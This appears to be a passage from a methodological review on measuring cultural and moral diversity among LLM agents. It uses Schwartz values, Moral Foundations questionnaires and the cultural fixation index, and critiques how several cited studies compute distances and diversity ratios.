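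Researchers can also test the circular order of the values. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, if willingness to take risks correlates most strongly with stimulation, its correlations with the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. They should be lowest on the far side, at security, conformity or tradition. Agents should pass the same test before anyone treats their ten scores as Schwartz values. Agents that fail may still differ from one another, but the names of the values won't describe those differences.

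The European Social Survey measures the values with 21 short portraits of people, such as someone who finds it important to be creative. For each portrait, respondents choose one of six options, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Universalism has three portraits and every other value has two. The GESIS documentation defines a value's score as the mean of its ratings, so moving one answer by one option changes the score by half a point for every value except universalism. In the survey's first round, the portraits had equal loadings across 20 countries, but this doesn't show that the loadings are equal between people and agents.

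### Subtracting a respondent's own mean

Some respondents say that nearly every portrait is very much like them, while others rarely go beyond "somewhat like me". GESIS therefore recommends centring, which means subtracting a respondent's mean over all the items from each of their scores. The centred scores measure how much more or less the respondent cares about each value than about values in general.

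Suppose three agents rate one value from each higher-order group, with 6 for the greatest importance:

| Agent | Self-direction | Benevolence | Security | Power | Mean | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.25 | 0.75, 0.75, −0.25, −1.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.75, 0.75, −0.25, −1.25 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.25 | −1.25, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75 |

Agents A and B differ by two points on every value, so their Euclidean distance is √(4 × 2²) = 4, or 40 per cent of the largest possible distance. After centring, it is zero. The distance between A and C is √10 ≈ 3.2 both before and after centring. On the raw scores, A is therefore closer to C than to B, although A and B have identical priorities and C's are almost the reverse.

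For any two respondents with k scores, the raw distance splits into two parts:

raw distance² = centred distance² + k × (difference between their means)²

For A and B, this gives 16 = 0 + 4 × 2². The formula is exact when each mean covers the same k scores and nearly exact for the 21 portraits.

Centring can raise or lower the diversity ratio. Suppose the average squared distance between people is 30, of which 10 comes from differences in their mean scores and 20 from differences in their priorities. A group of agents on one backbone might share a bias towards agreement and have a squared distance of 20, all from priorities. Centring would raise their ratio from √(20/30) = 0.82 to 1, so the raw scores would show a shortfall in diversity even though the agents' priorities differ as much as people's. Agents on several backbones, each with its own bias, might have a squared distance of 30, with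 10 from priorities and 20 from mean scores. Centring would lower their ratio from 1 to √(10/20) = 0.71. This second case is a real danger because Meyer and colleagues attributed much of the variation between models to bias towards one end of the scale.

Centring also has drawbacks. It removes any real difference in how much respondents care about things in general, but this loss is small because Schwartz's theory is about priorities. An agent that gives the same answer to every portrait gets ten zeros and looks like a person with perfectly balanced priorities, so researchers should count such flat profiles separately. Any nine centred scores determine the tenth, so Mahalanobis distance doesn't work unless researchers drop one value.

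An alternative is to estimate the bias separately, as Strack and Dobewall did with European Social Survey data from 33 countries. Their model divides the variance of the 21 items into acquiescence, a general tendency to agree, and two axes, one from growth to protection and the other from a social to a personal focus. For agents, this would measure the bias as well as remove it from the value scores.

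### Separate values for countries

Schwartz has a second theory for whole societies. In Schwartz (2011), in *Studying Values*, he recalls that the opportunity to develop it arose quite unexpectedly, after his theory of individual values. It has seven cultural orientations, which answer three problems that every society faces:

- How far people belong to their group: embeddedness, as opposed to intellectual autonomy and affective autonomy (freedom to pursue one's own ideas and one's own pleasures).
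- How to get people to act responsibly towards one another: hierarchy or egalitarianism.
- How to treat the natural and social world: mastery or harmony.

The two theories group the same questions differently. A person who wants authority rarely values humility much, and the ten-value circle places authority under power and humility under tradition. But a society with strict ranks expects some members to exercise authority and others to be humble, so at the country level both belong to hierarchy.

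Averaging the ten values over a country's respondents therefore gives the priorities of its average resident, not its position on the seven orientations. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) argues against any averaging, because it hides which values go together within individuals. The paper proposes describing a culture by how common each pattern of individual priorities is. An agent that represents a typical Brazilian fits the seven orientations better than the ten values, but, as with Hofstede's dimensions, it is still a single respondent in a space meant for comparing societies.

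### How little of the variation lies between countries

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared countries using three datasets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about priorities across countries. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity seemed well suited to measuring culture as a system of shared meanings. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out differences in response style as an explanation.

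If the 9-to-15-fold estimate in *A New Way to Look at the Data* refers to variance, 6 to 10 per cent of the total variance lies between countries, although the share may differ for a particular value.

Because this share is so small, a group with one agent per country will be much less diverse than a group with one person per country if each agent holds its country's average values. If the share is 8 per cent and individual scores on a value have a standard deviation of one point within each country, two national averages typically differ by 0.42 points on that value, and two people from different countries by 1.47 points.

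Five agents that perfectly reproduced the average priorities of their countries would therefore have a diversity ratio of only 0.28 against individuals. Their ratio against national averages would be 1, but that comparison is fragile because the typical difference is 0.42 points, and changing one answer by one point moves a two-item value by 0.5. If noise gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the example for Hofstede's questionnaire, two agents with the same identity would typically differ by 0.30 points on a two-item value. Noise would then make up about a third of the squared distance between the five otherwise perfect agents.

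A better test would give every country many agents with different backgrounds and separate their variance into a part within countries and a part between countries. Suppose the agents have half the total variance of people, but 40 per cent of it lies between countries, compared with 8 per cent for people. The Nigerian agents would then be too similar to one another, and their average would be too far from the Brazilian average. The average difference between pairs of agents from different countries would show only that diversity was too low.

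Countries differ little on Schwartz's values partly because he looked for values that people recognise everywhere. The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map were instead chosen because countries answer them differently. Agents that have mainly learned striking national differences, such as those in attitudes to homosexuality, could therefore do well on the map without reproducing the smaller differences in priorities.

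### Communities that cover the circle by design

Researchers can also assign values to agents directly, without using countries, to create a group with widely spread priorities. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, building communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B.

The personas came from 84 ethical dilemmas, many of which force a choice between values such as honesty and loyalty. A human labeller noted which Schwartz values each dilemma involved. A model wrote a story reflecting the value, and a second model removed stories that were illogical or hard to believe. The agent then drew its values from the story and wrote a short statement about them, for example about staying true to oneself despite criticism. Huang and colleagues expected this to give more coherent and human-like personas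 than the name of a value alone.

In homogeneous communities, all the agents had values from one higher-order group. In balanced communities, the agents' values covered all four groups, and in control communities, the agents had basic personas without assigned values. Agents with assigned values held either one value or two neighbouring ones. In each community, the agents chose partners for one-to-one conversations over 25 rounds. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community, and the agents discussed the proposals but did not formally vote on them.

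The agents' values affected whom they talked to. Control agents formed loose clusters with no clear theme. Agents with one value mostly talked to agents with similar values, so their clusters were tight and had few links between them. Agents with two values formed more links across clusters. In the largest communities, agents with diverse values discussed governance and ethical dilemmas, while control agents mostly exchanged polite small talk.

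Huang and colleagues combined the depth of conversation, the quality of the rules and resilience on safety into one score. Balanced communities scored highest, followed by homogeneous ones and then the controls. Larger communities also scored higher, although the gain was smaller from 10 to 30 agents than from 4 to 10. Communities of two-value agents proposed roughly 20 to 30 per cent more high-quality rules than those of one-value agents.

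The researchers also sorted the rules by political philosophy. Rousseauian rules emphasise cooperation and consensus, Lockean rules emphasise individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbesian rules emphasise hierarchy and order. Nearly 90 per cent of the control agents' rules were Rousseauian. Among the rules of agents with assigned values, 80.3 per cent were Rousseauian and 15.7 per cent were Lockean. The chance that two randomly chosen rules belong to different philosophies therefore rose from just under 0.2 to 0.33. Agents who valued power or security leaned more towards Hobbesian rules.

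These percentages come from comparing agents that have values with agents that have none, so they don't isolate the effect of diversity. A community devoted entirely to power might also write fewer Rousseauian rules than the controls. The comparison between balanced and homogeneous communities is more relevant, but Huang and colleagues report only its direction for the combined score. They also warn in the abstract that extreme heterogeneity causes instability, but the fully balanced communities scored highest in their results.

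Diversity in this study means coverage of the circle, which the researchers set in advance. They did not calculate distances between the agents or compare them with people. Coverage and distance can even move in opposite directions. Imagine the ten values evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, and place every agent at the position of its value:

| Balanced community | Average distance over pairs |
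|---|---|
| 4 agents, one in each quarter | 1.61 |
| 10 agents, one per value | 1.40 |
| 30 agents, three per value | 1.31 |

Going from 4 to 10 agents improves coverage but also adds neighbours, which lowers the average distance. Going to 30 adds duplicates. So if the agents were spread this evenly, the larger communities' higher scores cannot come from a greater average distance.

A balanced community is also probably more divided than any real population. People everywhere tend to rank benevolence high and power low, while a tenth of the agents in a balanced community might be devoted to power alone. The study is evidence about the effects of sharply different motives, but it doesn't show whether a Brazilian and a Chinese agent would differ enough to produce the same effects.

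### Turning survey questions into Schwartz scores

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey doesn't include Schwartz's portraits, although earlier waves had a short set. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues instead derived Schwartz scores from 242 of the wave's questions. They had five language models choose which of the ten values each question reflected, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They then put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers for each value. The same procedure could produce scores for other dimensions, including moral foundations.

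The paper's example raises doubts about the conversion. All five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Someone who values friends therefore scores higher on two conflicting values, and one answer counts twice in the distance. Benevolence, which concerns people close to oneself, seems a more obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models with similar training data can make the same mistake. The study also measured the values of at least four of these five models.

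Averaging changes the distances too. Suppose n questions belong to one value, all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of r across respondents. The typical difference between two respondents' scores, as a share of their typical difference on one question, is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

With 24 questions and a correlation of 0.05, this is 0.30. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.48. People often combine traditional views on one subject with liberal views on another, while a model playing a traditional person may give the traditional answer every time. Because of this stereotyped consistency, agents that disagree exactly as much as people do on each question could have a diversity ratio of 0.48 / 0.30 = 1.6 after the conversion.

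The number of questions per value matters for the same reason. If the questions have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, a score from two questions has 4.7 times the variance of a score from 50, and therefore 4.7 times the influence on the squared distance. The study may have this imbalance. In its table of two models' scores and how far different interventions shifted them, nearly all the figures for power are close to multiples of one sixth, as the average of two four-option questions would be. Dividing each score by its standard deviation among people would even out the weights.

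Zhang and colleagues do not describe any centring. They sorted the human respondents into five types, and the second largest, with 24.4 per cent of people, scores low on all ten values. If values are priorities, nobody can give low priority to all of them. This group's average is at a distance of 0.499 from the global average, and a drop of 0.16 on every value would be enough to produce that distance. Centring would move a group with such a uniform drop back to the global average.

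The gap between models and people could have a similar cause. The closed models were on average 0.984 from the human average, as far as they would be if they scored 0.31 higher on every value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have settled on an idealised set of values outside the human range, but a general tendency to choose favourable answers could explain some of that distance. Centring is harder to justify here than with the portraits, because the survey's questions have different scales and a respondent's overall mean reflects more than a tendency to agree. The researchers could still report how much of the squared distance comes from the difference in means.

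The human figures fit the evidence that countries differ little. The greatest distance between two countries is 0.484. This includes differences in spread as well as in averages, so no two national averages can be farther apart than that. Zhang and colleagues give the average distance between humans as 0.527, so even the two most different countries are closer together than two typical people. However, the 0.527 appears in a column of distances to the global average. If it is one of those, two typical people are about 0.75 apart, and the gap between individual and national differences is larger.

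None of this measures the cultural diversity of agents, because the models had no national identities. Zhang and colleagues asked each question in 625 contexts that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and rank. For 11 of 21 models, the answers varied less than those of the least varied human population. This result compares how one model's answers vary between situations with how people differ from each other, so it is little evidence of how far apart a model's Brazilian and Chinese agents would be.

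The conversion is easy to check because respondents in the earlier waves answered both the portraits and many of the ordinary questions. If the converted scores are valid, they should correlate with the same people's portrait scores and reproduce Schwartz's circle of values.

### Schwartz values in free text

Schwartz scores can also come from text that agents write freely. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people from 14 language communities for the morals of 14 novels, based on plot summaries. They collected 588 human morals, three per story in each language, and had models answer as native speakers from the same countries. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled which of Schwartz's ten values, if any, were expressed in the human morals and in 392 morals that the same two models had written.

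The models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence even more often than the human-written morals did, and underrepresented rarer values such as power and hedonism. Wu and Piper cite earlier findings that cultures differ mainly in how strongly they endorse the less popular values, so this could reduce diversity by more than the rarity of those values suggests. Culture made little difference to the human-written morals overall. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two of them for the same story scored 0.42 if they were written in different languages and only 0.011 more if they were written in the same language.

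The labels also depended heavily on the model that assigned them. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9 per cent of the human morals, compared with 4.8 per cent for Gemini. If a moral without a label gets ten zeros, two such morals have a distance of zero even when their lessons are unrelated. This would affect about 13 per cent of random pairs of human morals with GPT-4o's labels and 0.2 per cent with Gemini's, so changing the labelling model would change the human reference.

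## Moral Foundations: a space limited to moral judgement

Moral Foundations Theory covers only what people judge to be right or wrong, whereas Schwartz's values cover whatever they find important in life, including pleasure and ambition. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why moral codes differ so much between cultures. In their account, people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, called foundations, and each culture builds its own rules on them. Brahmins in India, for example, consider it immoral for a son to eat meat in the ten days after his father's death. Few Westerners have such a rule, but according to the theory, they share the intuition about purity behind it.

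### From five foundations to six

The theory originally had five foundations. Care and fairness are called individualising because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called binding because they hold groups together. The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, six per foundation. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements in half of the items, and how much they agree with a moral statement in the other half.

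Critics objected that fairness can mean either that everyone gets the same or that people get what they have earned. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) therefore split it into equality and proportionality and introduced a new questionnaire. Across 19 countries, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. With a single fairness score, an agent that wants equal incomes could get the same result as one that wants hard work rewarded.

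Respondents to the second questionnaire rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). For instance, "I believe chastity is an important virtue" measures purity. A foundation's score is the mean of its six ratings, so changing one answer by one point moves the score by a sixth of a point, compared with half a point for most of Schwartz's values.

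### Which foundations separate countries

Atari and colleagues gave the new items to 3,902 people, about 205 in each of the 19 countries. Their national averages and standard deviations give the following picture, in which the last column estimates how much of the variation among all respondents lies between countries:

| Foundation | Lowest average | Highest average | Standard deviation between countries | The same without Japan | Share of variance between countries |
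|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 14% |
| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 10% |
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 15% |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 19% |
| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 17% |
| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 31% |

Countries differ most on purity, which accounts for about a third of the average squared distance between them, or nearly half if Japan is excluded. Much of this difference is religious. Muslims in the sample averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. A backbone that associates each country with little more than its main religion could therefore reproduce much of the human variation on purity.

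Across all six foundations, about 18 per cent of the variance lies between countries. Agents that matched their countries' averages perfectly would therefore have a diversity ratio of √0.18, or about 0.42, relative to individuals from different countries. The corresponding ratio in the example for Schwartz's values is 0.28.

Japan has the lowest average on five of the six foundations, and Egypt has the highest on five. They are 3.58 points apart in Euclidean distance, more than any other pair. Nearly all of this distance comes from a difference in the overall level of their ratings. Egypt's mean over the six scores is 1.45 points higher than Japan's, which accounts for 6 × 1.45² = 12.6 of the squared distance of 12.8. After centring, which subtracts each country's mean from its scores, the two countries are only 0.44 apart. Ireland and Kenya are 1.40 apart on the raw scores and still 0.96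 apart after centring, which makes them the more distant of the two pairs.

We cannot tell from the averages whether the Japanese respondents have weaker moral convictions or are more reluctant to say that a statement describes them very well. Centring is harder to defend here than with Schwartz's values, because moral foundations are not defined as competing priorities, and someone can care strongly about all six. It makes sense to report the diversity ratio with and without centring.

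### How agreement lowers the distance

Ireland and Kenya also show that agreement on a few foundations can hide sharp disagreement on the others. Their averages differ by only 0.19 on care, 0.06 on equality and 0.05 on proportionality, but by 0.66 on loyalty, 0.58 on authority and 1.07 on purity, the three binding foundations. The mean gap is 0.44 points over all six foundations and 0.77 over the binding three. The normalised Euclidean distance is 0.14 over all six, 0.20 over the binding three and 0.27 on purity alone.

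Suppose two societies differ by a fraction d of the scale on each of k dimensions out of n, and agree on the rest. Their mean absolute distance is (k/n) × d, and their normalised Euclidean distance is √(k/n) × d. If they disagree on only one foundation out of six, the mean absolute distance is therefore 17 per cent of d, and the normalised Euclidean distance is 41 per cent of d.

For the 19 countries, the root-mean-square distance over all pairs is 1.31 points, or 13 on a scale of 0 to 100. Xu and colleagues' human reference on raw survey answers was 44. This difference doesn't show that countries agree about morality and disagree about everything else, because national averages never get close to the ends of a scale, while the most common answers, which Xu and colleagues used, often do.

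The diversity ratio largely removes this problem, because agreement lowers the distance for people and agents alike. But random errors can still inflate the ratio on foundations where people agree. Suppose human populations differ by 0.8 points on each binding foundation and by 0.1 on each of the others. The agents reproduce half of each binding difference (0.4 points) and differ by 0.3 points on each of the other foundations through error. Their ratio is 0.50 on the binding foundations but √(0.75 / 1.95) = 0.62 on all six, because the errors are counted as moral diversity. A separate ratio for each foundation would reveal where the errors inflate the result.

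Averaging six items keeps the errors fairly small. If each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, two agents with the same identity are typically 0.42 points apart over the six foundations. That is about a tenth of the squared distance between the 19 countries. With Hofstede's formulas, the same noise produced a distance nearly as large as the human one.

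### Whether the questionnaires work alike across countries

The evidence on the first questionnaire is mixed. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested its 20-item short form in 27 countries and did not find the invariance needed to compare the countries. According to a Dutch validation study, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, the five foundations correlated so highly in most of these countries that the statistical model could not separate them. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) used the same short form in 30 societies and reached the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*.

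Atari and colleagues object that Doğruyol and colleagues divided the societies into two blocs, WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD, which can hide differences within a bloc. If an item has a loading of 0.9 in one country and 0.3 in another, their average is the same as if both had a loading of 0.6. Cultural diversity involves distances between individual countries, so Iurino and Saucier's test is more relevant.

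The second questionnaire does much better. Atari and colleagues used a method that tolerates some unequal loadings and baselines, usually up to 25 per cent. No loadings were unequal for five of the foundations, and only 2.6 per cent were for purity. The share of unequal baselines for those five ranged from 5.3 per cent for care to 24.6 per cent for loyalty, but for purity it was 39.5 per cent, which is above the usual limit.

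Purity therefore fails the test, although it contributes more than any other foundation to the distance between countries. Leaving out Argentina and Chile, where Atari and colleagues mostly trace the problem, would not solve it, because their percentages imply that the two countries account for only ten of about 45 unequal baselines. The most uneven item, which compares the human body to a temple and is more closely related to authority than to purity, also accounts for ten of the 45, including one in Argentina. A cautious researcher could calculate the diversity ratio with and without purity. Excluding it reduces the typical distance between the 19 countries from 1.31 to 1.06.

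The test also cannot distinguish a response style that lowers every rating by the same amount from weaker endorsement of every foundation, so passing it does not resolve the doubt about Japan.

The division into individualising and binding foundations also does not hold everywhere. In an American sample, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations formed another. Among the 19 countries, only Ireland and New Zealand had the same two groups. Peru had two groups with different members, and in the remaining 16 countries all six foundations formed a single group. Reducing the six scores to an individualising axis and a binding axis would apply a largely American pattern to the rest of the world, so keeping all six is a better choice.

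The human samples are also limited. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), Atari and colleagues acknowledge that they reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey. Their 19 countries do not include Brazil or China, two of the five in Xu and colleagues' main group. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers both, and gave the questionnaire to 4,309 people in 21 countries. But it tested in English and accepted only fluent speakers, who may differ less from country to country than the general populations do.

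### Agents from 19 countries

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the second questionnaire to agents representing the 19 countries in Atari and colleagues' main study. The agents ran on a small and a large model from each of three open families, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The prompt contained only the task and the agent's cultural origin, and each agent answered the questionnaire 50 times with the model's default settings.

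Münker mistakenly describes the questionnaire as having a liberty foundation and a single fairness foundation. The items and the results tables divide fairness into equality and proportionality, and no item measures liberty. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* notes that liberty is one of several additional foundations other researchers have explored. The scoring key in Münker's appendix also mislabels the authority items as care, so anyone reusing it should correct it first.

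Münker concludes that language models homogenise moral diversity. In the paper's chart, the human averages vary widely on loyalty, authority and purity, while the agents on Llama 3.1 8B cluster together, especially on loyalty and authority. The agents on Mistral 7B vary more, but their answers are far from the human ones.

A statistical test of each item gives a less uniform result. For each backbone, it checks whether answers vary more between countries than chance variation between runs would explain. The errors in the last column are averages over the 19 countries:

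| Backbone | Items with a significant country effect, out of 36 | Average error against people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 123B | 32 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 2.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 3.49 |

Münker writes that most of the tests were not significant, but the published table shows 143 significant results out of 216. Another 14 tests have no result. Thirteen of these are for Llama 3.3 70B, including all six care items. In the text, Münker attributes this model's missing results to answers that hardly varied, which would be evidence of homogenisation. The table's caption attributes them to too few valid answers, which would only be evidence of refusals or formatting errors.

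A statistically significant difference between countries can still be far smaller than the real one. With 50 runs for each of 19 countries, a test will typically reach significance when the standard deviation between countries is only a ninth of the random variation. If an agent's answers vary randomly by 0.5 points, a standard deviation of less than 0.06 points between countries is enough, whereas the real national averages have standard deviations of 0.29 to 0.54. The two Qwen models clearly respond to the country in the prompt, but the test does not measure how much.

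The Mistral 7B agents are more spread out on the chart than the Llama 3.1 8B agents, but country had a significant effect on only two items. Most of the spread is therefore probably noise.

The errors also need to be interpreted with caution. Münker calls them mean absolute differences, but seven of the 114 values behind the averages are above 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. The errors may instead be sums or Euclidean distances over several foundations. If so, they can still be used to rank the backbones, but they should not be read as points on the scale.

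The pattern of errors does support homogenisation for two backbones. Mistral 7B's errors are largest for Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where people give high ratings, and smallest for Japan, where people give low ones. We would expect this pattern if its agents gave low ratings regardless of country. Llama 3.3 70B shows the opposite pattern, with its largest error for Japan and its smallest for Nigeria and Egypt, as if its agents all gave high ratings.

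The errors do not support Münker's further conclusion that the models represent Western cultures better than non-Western ones. Averaged over the six backbones, the error is higher for the five European countries (1.57) than for the five African ones (1.42).

The study gives good reason to suspect homogenisation in some backbones, but it does not measure how much diversity is missing. Measuring this would require the distances between the agents, or the ratio of standard deviations that Zhong and colleagues used for Hofstede's dimensions.

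### Changing the language instead of the identity

Other researchers looked for moral differences by changing the language of the questionnaire. Hämmerl and colleagues (2022) used the first questionnaire in five languages and found that multilingual models struggled to capture cultural differences. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) used the second questionnaire in eight languages, with 100 runs per language on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. Aksoy did not assign the agents a country.

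The language had a significant effect on every foundation, but some of the differences were in the opposite direction to those found among people. On all four models, purity scores were 0.2 to 0.3 points higher in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. Among people, purity tends to rise with cultural distance from the United States, and the four Arab countries in Atari and colleagues' study averaged between 3.74 and 4.19. A diversity score would still count the models' differences in full because the distance between two sets of scores doesn't depend on which is higher.

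A language is also a poor substitute for a country. Atari and colleagues used the English questionnaire in Ireland, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria and South Africa, where average purity scores range from 2.51 to 3.80. Aksoy drew 100 human responses per language from that dataset, so the English reference combines societies with very different scores. If agents are meant to differ by country, their prompts need to name the country.

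### A Norwegian test of whether agents read the questions

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses the first questionnaire to compare 1,282 Norwegians with six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questionnaire includes two control items with obvious answers, one low and one high. About 92 per cent of the human respondents passed the researchers' check on these items, but three of the six models failed it. Some of the failing models had average scores close to the human ones because they gave flat or middling answers to everything.

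A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed with a probability of 99 per cent when 1 was the lowest rating but 30 per cent with the scale reversed. It was apparently responding to the position of the number rather than its meaning. Studies of cultural diversity should include such checks, because an agent that ignores the questions adds only noise or sameness to the group.

The researchers then told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian in a web survey, without describing Norwegian morals. This brought the three attentive models 44 to 77 per cent closer to the Norwegian average in squared Mahalanobis distance, or roughly 25 to 52 per cent closer in ordinary distance. For Gemma 4, the squared distance fell from 3.65 to 2.05. Without a persona, reversing the scale had lowered the same model's result from 5.42 to 2.80, so for this model the format of the question mattered at least as much as the nationality.

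Descriptions of moral views had a much larger effect. Switching from a persona that emphasised the individualising foundations to one that emphasised the binding foundations moved Gemma 4's scores by an average of 16 points in the expected directions, on a scale from 6 to 36. The standard deviation among Norwegians is 4 to 5 points. At least some backbones can therefore produce very different moral profiles when the prompt describes them. The study covers only one country, so it cannot show how far apart a Norwegian and a Nigerian agent would be when the prompt gives only the nationality.

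### What the space leaves out

None of the 36 items covers trust in strangers or institutions, feelings of economic security, or political participation. The equality items concern how money and other resources are distributed, but not the respondent's own circumstances. Two agents could therefore have identical moral profiles even if one trusts the courts and signs petitions and the other does neither.

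These omissions matter most when agents have to cooperate or make collective decisions. Whether an agent lends money to a stranger depends partly on trust, and whether it supports a public project may depend on whether it expects the government to deliver. A group with a diversity ratio of 1 on moral foundations could still behave far too uniformly when simulating these decisions. The Inglehart–Welzel map measures some of what is missing through its questions on trust and petitions, and Greco and colleagues scored their personas in both spaces.

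The moral foundations overlap considerably with only some of Schwartz's values. In a mostly American sample, Atari and colleagues found correlations of 0.68 to 0.76 between the three binding foundations and a set of Schwartz items on tradition, obedience and respect. The foundations have no counterpart to stimulation or hedonism, so they would not capture a difference between agents that seek novelty and agents that avoid it.

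Moral foundations fit better when the agents' task is a moral judgement, such as ruling on an ethical dilemma or moderating online comments. Davani and colleagues collected their moral scores to help explain why people from different regions disagree about which comments are offensive. For agents that stand in for these people, differences in purity and loyalty may matter more than differences in trust.

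## Comparing whole distributions of answers

Most of the comparisons so far place each country at a single point, either its average answer or its most common one. Suppose that 51 per cent of people in one country answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and 49 per cent do in another. The distance between the majority answers is 1, the largest possible, while the distance between the means is 0.02. Only 0.0004 of the combined variance in answers lies between the countries, and the rest is disagreement within each country.

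Representing each country by a single answer can also hide a real difference. If 51 per cent of people say yes in one country and 99 per cent in the other, the distance between the majority answers is zero. But the means differ by 0.48, and 31 per cent of the variance is between the countries.

Near-ties are a particular problem for a human reference built from majority answers, like the one Xu and colleagues used. If exactly 51 per cent of people in each of two countries would answer yes to a question, surveys of 1,000 people per country would show opposite majorities about 39 per cent of the time through sampling error alone. The countries would then appear maximally different on that question, and two agents that correctly gave the same answer would appear to lack diversity. Enough questions like this would inflate the human reference and lower the diversity ratio.

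### The cultural fixation index

One way to avoid the problem comes from population genetics. The fixation index measures how much of the genetic variation in a set of populations lies between the populations. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, applied it to culture by treating each survey question as a position in the genome and each answer as a gene variant. For one question,

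index = (T − W) / T

Here T is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and W is the same chance for two people from the same country. In the 51/49 example, T is 0.5 and W is 0.4998, so the index is 0.0004. The distance between two countries is the average index over all questions.

The paper also includes a more detailed formula that divides by the number of groups minus one. With two countries, this doubles every value, so two completely opposed populations would score 2. The paper gives the maximum as 1, so the version above appears to be the intended one.

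Muthukrishna and colleagues used the World Values Survey waves of 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, with 170,247 respondents from 80 countries. These are some of the distances:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| New Zealand | 0.053 | 0.162 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| Mexico | 0.077 | 0.138 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
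| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Even the largest distances from the United States or China are below 0.3, which fits the earlier evidence that most variation in values lies within countries. Two countries can be equally far from a third without being similar to each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 from each other.

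The index ignores the order of answers, and the researchers merged categories on most ordered scales before calculating it. They combined "very important" with "rather important" and "not very important" with "not at all important", and kept any midpoint as a third category. No question kept more than four categories. They merged categories because people in some societies choose extreme options more readily than people in others, whatever their views. But merging also hides real differences in strength of opinion. If everyone in one country considers family very important and everyone in another considers it rather important, the distance between the two countries on that question is zero.

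Comparing distributions also changes which countries seem far apart. Across 59 countries, distance from the United States on the new index correlated at 0.41 with the Kogut–Singh distance on Hofstede's four oldest dimensions. For distance from China, the correlation was 0.01 with those four dimensions and 0.37 with all six, which supports using all six.

The result depends less on which questions are used. When distances were calculated from a random half of the questions, they correlated with the full version at 0.95 for distances from the United States and 0.87 for distances from China. But a random half keeps roughly the same mix of topics, so this doesn't show that a list covering only religion or only trust would give the same distances.

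Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within countries. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two Indian regions are, on average, about as far apart as the United States and Japan (0.115), so a single "Indian" agent leaves out a good deal of India's cultural diversity.

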